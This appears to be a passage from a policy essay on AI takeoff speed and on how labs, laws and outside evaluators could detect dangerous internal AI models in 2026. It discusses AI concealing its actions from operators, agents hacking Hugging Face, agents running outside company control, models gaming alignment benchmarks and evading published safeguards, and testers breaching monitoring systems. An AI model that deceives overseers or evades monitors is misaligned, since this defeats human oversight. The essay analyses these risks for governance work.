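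A lab can also speed up its work before AI can do a researcher's entire job. An agent that runs experiments well but chooses them badly can't replace a scientist, but it can help one run many more experiments. Erdil and Barnett's claim is about full automation, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled while people still supervised the research.

AI might become good at research before it becomes good at most jobs because labs choose what to train it for. According to *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, developers trained models on more and more general data from about 2019 to 2023, and the models improved at almost everything. Developers now rely more on carefully chosen data and practice tasks, so models improve most at what their developers care about. The essay's forecast is that public models will spend a year or two performing far below their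 potential at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the most talented staff will be working on skills that speed up further research. Automation would then come more abruptly for a teacher or a novelist than for an AI researcher.

Labs have a reason to first train AI that can do AI research, but the skills this requires overlap with the ones they sell. Coding agents help build the next model and are also a major commercial product. A lab that trains models to code is therefore likely to have some effect on the economy along the way, as Erdil and Barnett would expect. The overlap is smaller for skills such as designing training runs or deciding which experiments should get scarce chips. If AI progress speeds up mainly because models improve at those skills, sales will be a worse guide to the speedup.

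### Slow organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI a transformative technology. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. In their example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless people changed how they test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI would spread through society much more slowly than researchers developed it. They still expected a large effect, because by "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet.

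Kapoor and his co-authors' view is often grouped with Christiano's because both expect people to have time to respond, but they disagree about how quickly organisations will adopt AI. Christiano's view depends on businesses adopting weaker AI fast enough for it to transform the economy before a dangerous system arrives. If organisations are as slow as Kapoor and his co-authors think, AI's effects will appear late in economic statistics, making it more likely that a dangerous system comes first.

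Slow adoption is therefore reassuring only if something also slows down research inside labs or limits what a dangerous system can do outside them.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They think most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement measure the first kind. They tested frontier agents by asking them to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Kapoor and colleagues still take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

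The rejected papers are good evidence that agents could not yet do AI research alone. They are weaker evidence of how much the same agents help inside a lab, where researchers choose the questions, spot bad results and provide large amounts of computing power. METR likewise found that AI could not yet do the most important work at Anthropic alone, but still attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. An open-ended test would probably detect full automation better than it detects partial help.

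Outside the lab, a system that attacks people doesn't need them to adopt it. A hospital has to approve a diagnostic tool and train staff to use it, and a regulator may have to approve it too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a flaw in its security. Measures such as better defences and backup systems can still slow an attacker down. Kapoor and his co-authors call this kind of resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. It would help even if nobody knew a dangerous model existed.

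### Dangerous abilities without a useful weaker version

Christiano's argument works best when an ability is valuable in weaker forms. For example, a mediocre programmer is worth something, and a slightly better one is worth more. Some dangerous abilities may have little value in weaker forms.

Yudkowsky gives the example of concealment. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it. An AI that could hide everything could act. The weaker AI is only slightly less capable, but it does no harm, and its ability to deceive its developers earns no money. He thinks operators could make the problem worse by misreading an early warning. If a system avoided actions they disliked because it expected to be caught, they might just be pleased with its good behavior.

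The incidents of July 2026 count partly against this example, because the OpenAI agents' failures warned people while the damage was still small. A series of such failures could alert society even if GDP did not change. But those agents were apparently reckless rather than scheming, and a system that understood the consequences of being caught might give no warning.

Hacking is a middle case. AI with weaker hacking abilities is useful to defenders, so it has a market, but a lab may withhold the strongest version because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Broad economic effects would then lag behind the ability despite demand from customers.

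### The predictions and the evidence from 2026

Most of these researchers did not make predictions about 2026 that are easy to check, but their arguments imply different patterns, which the table compares with what happened. Christiano, Erdil and Barnett expect the economy to change first, while Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo think danger could come first. Kapoor and his co-authors expect organisations to determine how fast change happens.

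| Measure | If the economy changes first | If danger in a lab comes first | If organisations set the pace | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Grows fast until it affects the whole economy | May grow fast, but need not | Depends on how quickly organisations learn to use AI | Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year |
| Employment | Changes widely before AI is dangerous | May hardly change beforehand | Changes slowly | US unemployment was 4.0% in November, though hiring had stalled |
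| Internal-external gap | Stays small because labs need sales | Need only outlast the research that leads to danger | Could be any size | Weeks to a few months at Anthropic |
| Research speed | Rises gradually as AI spreads | Rises before the wider economy does | Open-ended work holds it back | Roughly doubled at Anthropic |

The revenue figures support Christiano's view. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so part of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Anthropic's growth has since slowed to 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to a little under fivefold a year.

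Yudkowsky allowed that a company might make a lot of money from a precursor to dangerous AI for a few months. He was more doubtful that weaker AI would get through regulation and into wide use. Coding agents have since become a large business with little need for regulators' permission. He did not emphasise this possibility in 2021, when his examples came from vaccines, housing and transport, where permission matters far more.

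Even so, sales are small compared with the US economy. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year, about 0.2% of a $30 trillion economy. If it grew fivefold a year, it would reach about 1% after one year and nearly 6% after two. Some of that money comes from other countries and some replaces spending on other software, so the effect on US output would be smaller. But rapid sales growth could have a visible economic effect within a few years, and a dangerous system might take longer than that to develop.

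The data on productivity and employment fit Yudkowsky's view better, but they fit the view of Kapoor and his co-authors equally well. Customers bought far more AI without any clear jump in output per worker. The official figures may miss some of the effect. Epoch AI estimates that they have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States, and it thinks the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. That would be a large economic effect, but it comes from selling chips and is weak evidence of how much work AI does for the businesses that use it.

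The gap at Anthropic is compatible with every view. It was short enough to suggest that competition and the need for revenue still mattered, but the company had time to use Mythos Preview on its own work before the public had anything comparable.

The evidence on research speed partly supports each side. In the spring, Todd thought AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. By November, Lifland and his co-authors estimated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The two estimates use different evidence, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A gradual increase would favour Christiano's claim that AI gives mediocre help with self-improvement before it gives great help. But research sped up before broad productivity did, which is the order Kokotajlo warned about. The papers that reviewers rejected support Kapoor and his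 co-authors' view that open-ended research is still a serious obstacle.

None of this settles whether danger will come first, since a lab can double its pace of research without having a dangerous system. If building one takes several more years of internal research, businesses could catch up in the meantime. It would be more informative to see whether AI takes over most of a lab's research before or after it clearly raises productivity elsewhere.

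The ordinary growth of 2026 makes it harder to accept Christiano's argument while also expecting extremely powerful AI soon. If a one-year doubling of the world economy began in 2030, the takeoff would count as slow by his test only if the economy had grown by an average of 19% a year from 2026 to 2029. Kokotajlo raised this problem after the 2021 debate, and he mostly responded by expecting less economic warning rather than by expecting powerful AI later. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano had said that human-level AI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

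## Measures that could register danger inside a lab

Growth statistics cannot show whether an unreleased model is dangerous, but people who test the model, watch it work or read the lab's records may be able to tell. In 2026 these people were mostly the lab's own staff, and outsiders usually learned what they found weeks or months later. Several laws and proposals are meant to shorten that delay, or to stop labs from using a new model for research until someone has checked it.

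| Measure | What people observe | Who observes it | When | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Whether a model has an ability the lab named in advance | The lab's staff | When the lab assesses a model | Tests stop working, or the lab changes the threshold |
| Legal disclosure | The lab's account of its internal use | Regulators, and sometimes the public | Every few months, or before a release | The account is vague or late |
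| Outside access | Internal records, test results and staff at work | Evaluators the lab lets in | During a visit, or continuously | The lab limits what they see or publish |
| Waiting period | Tests of a finished model | The lab and any evaluators present | Before the model does AI research | The wait is too short or loosely defined |
| Release before research use | How the model behaves with customers | Anyone | The first months after release | Customers misuse it, or get a different version |

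### Thresholds in the labs' safety policies

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a lab names in advance as a reason for more caution. The lab's staff test important models and judge whether any has reached it. They can do this before anyone outside the lab has the model, which is too early for any measure based on sales or output.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered a model that the company did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model appeared more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

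Thresholds can only catch dangers that someone thought to list. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that the company's core threat models cover autonomy, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

Tests also saturate, meaning they no longer register gains in capability. Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A lab in that position has to rely on trends, surveys and judgement.

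### Anthropic's factor of 2

One of Anthropic's thresholds is an early warning that AI is dramatically accelerating AI research. The company judges this by whether research has become twice as fast. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had read a private version, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it looked as though Anthropic had crossed it.

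Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. "Twice as fast" could refer to several things, and estimates for Anthropic fall on both sides of 2:

| What the factor measures | Estimate | Has it reached 2? |
|---|---|---|
| How much more researchers produce with AI | About 4, from the March staff survey | Yes |
| Progress in October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 | Borderline |
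| The part of that increase due to AI | About 1.7 | No |
| Progress compared with having no AI at all, if AI had already added 15% in the earlier period | About 2.0 | Borderline |

The 15% is invented, and the middle two estimates come from METR's figures for October, when Anthropic had newer models than in July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's comparison is with research done without AI. That comparison is in the last row and is the hardest to measure, because no one at Anthropic still works without AI.

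The public statement also obscured how close the estimate was to 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

If an estimate of 1.97 has a typical error of 0.3, and the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Lowering the estimate to 1.8 to allow for this would still leave a 25% chance. A lab that reports only whether its central estimate has passed 2 would report "not yet" in both cases, and also if the chance were 1%. An early warning should come while there is still doubt, so a lab could commit to acting once the chance of having crossed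 the threshold reaches, say, 20%.

Anthropic expressed this doubt only in the private version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's review came out about 12 weeks after the public report. It assessed the models Anthropic had used almost four months earlier.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its wider assessment, so readers cannot tell whether "plausible" means a 20% chance or an 80% chance. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He defended the redactions as a way to keep valuable details from rivals. That is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a weaker one to withhold how much doubt there is about a threshold, since a probability would not help a rival train a model.

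Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research, according to the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), which list the update among the changes since the February report. A change was arguably needed, as METR had objected in its review of the February report that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR also found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR said the report's evidence alone would probably have led it to reject Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

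Anthropic's old threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, according to The Next Web. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but the change is worrying because a lab that can change its thresholds as its models approach them might never have to report crossing one.

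Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, had not used its power to demand an outside review of the risk reports.

### What the law requires labs to report

California, New York and the European Union have rules that cover risks from internal use, though New York's law was not yet in force in December 2026.

| Rule | In force | What a lab must do about internal use | Who receives the information |
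|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Assess and manage catastrophic risk, and summarise its assessments every quarter | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Plan for and report on these risks, in nearly identical terms | New York State |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; the related legal duties began that August | Describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | The EU's AI Office |

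The EU code is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the California law nor the EU code specifies what information about internal models a lab should disclose. A lab could therefore report that it had assessed the risk and found it low, without giving the regulator enough detail to disagree.

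A lot can also happen between quarterly reports. If a lab starts using a model the day after it sends California a summary, the next summary may be three months away. At the recent trend of 29 index points a year, Anthropic's models improve by about 7 points in that time, which is more than Brinton's estimate of the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models.

Another weakness is the use of training compute to decide which models count. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives the threshold in SB 53 as 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan's December post, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some frontier models. If algorithms keep improving, a lab might train a dangerous model below the threshold. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so its threshold would cover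 more models.

Other duties apply only to models that a lab releases. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a report on a frontier model's catastrophic risks before its public release. Signatories of the EU code must send the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market. The essay on public deployment warns that such rules may delay releases without slowing internal use, which would widen the gap between the models a lab uses and those it releases. Making labs liable for harm could also widen this gap, because a model that only a lab's staff can use rarely injures anyone directly.

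Reports could instead be due when internal use begins. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a standard under which a lab would write a risk report each time it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and explain why this was safe. The same report would satisfy all three sets of rules. Amodei wants a similar duty in federal law. He proposes a risk assessment every time a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally (quoted in Lifland 2026: *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

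### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The disclosures would cover any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that helps train its own successor.

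Some of their questions would give outsiders numbers to follow over time:

- What share of the computing power the lab spends on running models internally goes to these privileged models?
- Do agents usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review?
- How do internal models score on a few public tests related to AI research?

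The share of changes to the training process that people review may be the most useful measure. If it fell from 90% to 20% in six months, people would be giving up control of that process, regardless of benchmark results. A lab could keep the share high by having tired staff approve changes they had barely read, so an outsider would also need to examine some of the reviews.

Charnock and colleagues would have labs report test scores after each major model update or every 90 days, whichever came first. They admit that the tests they suggest may be close to saturation. They also warn that a misaligned model could use published details of safeguards to evade them, so they propose publishing summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This protects the lab's secrets, but the public must trust the people who see the full version.

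*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds that are defined more precisely than most. The proposal followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries.

A lab reaches Clymer and colleagues' first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its research productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, the layoffs would halve it, so the lab crosses the threshold once AI more than doubles what each person produces. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic was 2.5 times, so the company may already have passed this threshold, although people still supervise all the research that Claude leads. The definition requires much less than Clymer and colleagues' description of the threshold as the point when agents "automate most internal research and engineering".

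By then, they argue, a lab's staff should still understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models. Staff should also be able to detect agents using large amounts of computing power without permission, for example to train another model.

The second threshold measures the danger more directly. AI agents cross it if they can quickly improve, for example within a year, enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The improvement must require less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run, and no more human help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. Before agents cross this threshold, labs should be ready to tell their governments promptly about catastrophic risks from internal models, and secure enough to stop spies and AI systems from stealing their software.

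Nobody can directly observe whether a lab has crossed the second threshold, because that depends on what agents could achieve over the following year. Staff would have to forecast this, with the uncertainty about r and computing power described earlier. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds communication tools rather than triggers for action, and note that most of the precautions take more than two years to prepare. A lab that waited for clear evidence of crossing either threshold would start preparing too late.

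### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly the same access as an employee. Unlike a regulator who reads a summary three months later, they could see when staff start using a new model, read the alerts from monitoring systems, and ask staff why they didn't act on one.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has committed to accepting embedded evaluators and has begun working with some. He wants the law to require all frontier companies to do the same.

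Earlier reviews relied on much narrower access. METR (2026) based its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on it.

Anthropic had even more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or block its publication. It did neither, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. But readers who see only the reviews a company allows cannot know whether it blocked a harsher one. The researchers expect different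 terms in future.

METR assessed research speed on better terms. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Even so, it told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

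Outside testers given access to labs' internal systems have found problems that the labs missed. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also uncovered several. These results are stronger evidence of how well safeguards work than a company's own description, because the testers tried to get past the safeguards.

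Evaluators can also compare companies, which matters because the public learns little from one open lab about what its rivals are using. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that agents inside a company might run outside its control. METR said that, except where the report noted it, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

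The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made on 29 September 2026, is meant to bring in more companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, and each auditor will work for the company it audits.

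That order illustrates a wider problem that Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to test it, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to game them. Cotra supports outside evaluation, but thinks standardised claims and accepted tests should come before talk of auditing. An auditor could confirm that a lab followed its safety policy without learning whether the policy works.

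Some parts of internal use are easier to audit. An evaluator can check when employees first used a model, whether the company's monitors were running, who approved a permission and how many alerts went unanswered. At OpenAI, someone with the authority to question the decision to keep testing after the June alert might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Such audits would catch ordinary carelessness, though they would not reveal a scheming model that behaved well.

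More access also creates more places from which to steal information. METR reported that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An organisation with employee-like access to several labs would be a much more attractive target.

METR has published a proposal on keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI, according to its website. Cotra argues that the evidence should be open so that other researchers can challenge the methods. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could then see the redacted evidence without Anthropic having to reveal it to competitors.

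### Waiting before a model works on its successor

A waiting period would give people time to examine a model before it affects the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones' capabilities. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement or understanding.

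Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. It has committed not to use each model that advances the frontier for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities until 14 days after training it (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic calls this an experiment and a first small step.

METR had 10 business days, or two weeks, with Mythos 5.1, which suggests that a 14-day wait would leave time for a few tests but little time to act on the results. METR's assessment of research speed took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. If nobody outside the lab tests the model during a wait, the wait would mostly delay research.

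Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would produce a system Anthropic could no longer control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the policy would delay that system by 84 days (6 × 14). He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, so he objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait on its own.

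His figure overstates how much the policy would delay the lab, as he intended, because researchers keep working with the previous model while they wait. Suppose the old model makes research 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. Researchers would get as much done in 14 days with the old model as in 11.2 days with the new one, so each wait would set the lab back only 2.8 days, or about 17 days over six generations. If the new model were a much larger improvement, each wait would set the lab back further.

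Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives estimates from a more detailed model:

| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model. He estimated that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would set back dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though he thought this estimate was somewhat too low.

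Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period and thinks even Anthropic's short one is useful practice, but he wants a much longer slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Since the United States does not lead China by enough to slow down alone for many years, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would also rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research than block individual models when they reach dangerous levels without adequate safeguards. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more reliably than danger, although a lab might disguise research as customer service or safety work.

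Waiting periods have similar loopholes. Staff often use snapshots before training ends, so a rule that covered only finished models would start too late. A lab could also release a series of small updates, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Capability research is also hard to separate from other work, because code that speeds up safety experiments can speed up training runs too. An embedded evaluator with access to usage logs could catch some of this. Without one, outsiders would have to trust the lab's claim that it had waited.

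### Releasing a model before it builds the next one

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would add the condition that a lab could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Users would then find the model's faults, and governments would see what it could do, before the lab used it to build the next one.

Under this rule, a lab could still take time to make a model safe before releasing it. It could add classifiers and monitoring, and make the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable had also been available to the public.

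The main objection is misuse. If a lab could use a model for its own research only after releasing it, the lab would have a strong reason to release it before its safeguards were ready. A determined user might then get help with a biological weapon, and would keep what they had learned even if the lab withdrew the model. Patel's reply, that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous for AI research, does not cover a well-aligned model that outsiders could misuse.

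The essay on public deployment argues that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over roughly one to five years, the effect is unclear, because defenders also need access to prepare, and a long delay could end in a sudden jump in what the public can do. The effect also depends on the threat. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than hacking, but a lab can train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions with less harm to defenders than if it refused hacking questions.

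According to the essay, helping rivals may be a larger drawback of releasing a model. Competitors can use a released model for their own research or train their models on its outputs, which would speed up the whole field. Patel suggests making the public version refuse frontier research, which would reduce this help but also prevent the public from ever seeing the model do the work that made it dangerous.

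As a test, public release would reveal a lot about a model's general abilities but less about the risk of using it inside the lab. OpenAI's hacking tests suggest that the same model can behave much better when it runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. A model could therefore behave well for 90 days in public while the version inside the lab, with fewer restrictions and more access, behaved much worse.

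When a lab delays release, however, everyone else learns about its AI later. The essay argues that the AI system that automates a lab's research will largely determine the goals of a later system that could take over. Waiting until just before public release to check the later system may be too late, since it might hide its misalignment or outmanoeuvre anyone trying to restrain it. Until the release, only the leading lab and a few officials would have seen how quickly AI was improving.

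For this reason, the essay recommends against delaying public release unless a lab also slows development and internal use. Patel's rule would impose that condition, because a lab that withheld a model from the public could not use it to build the next one.
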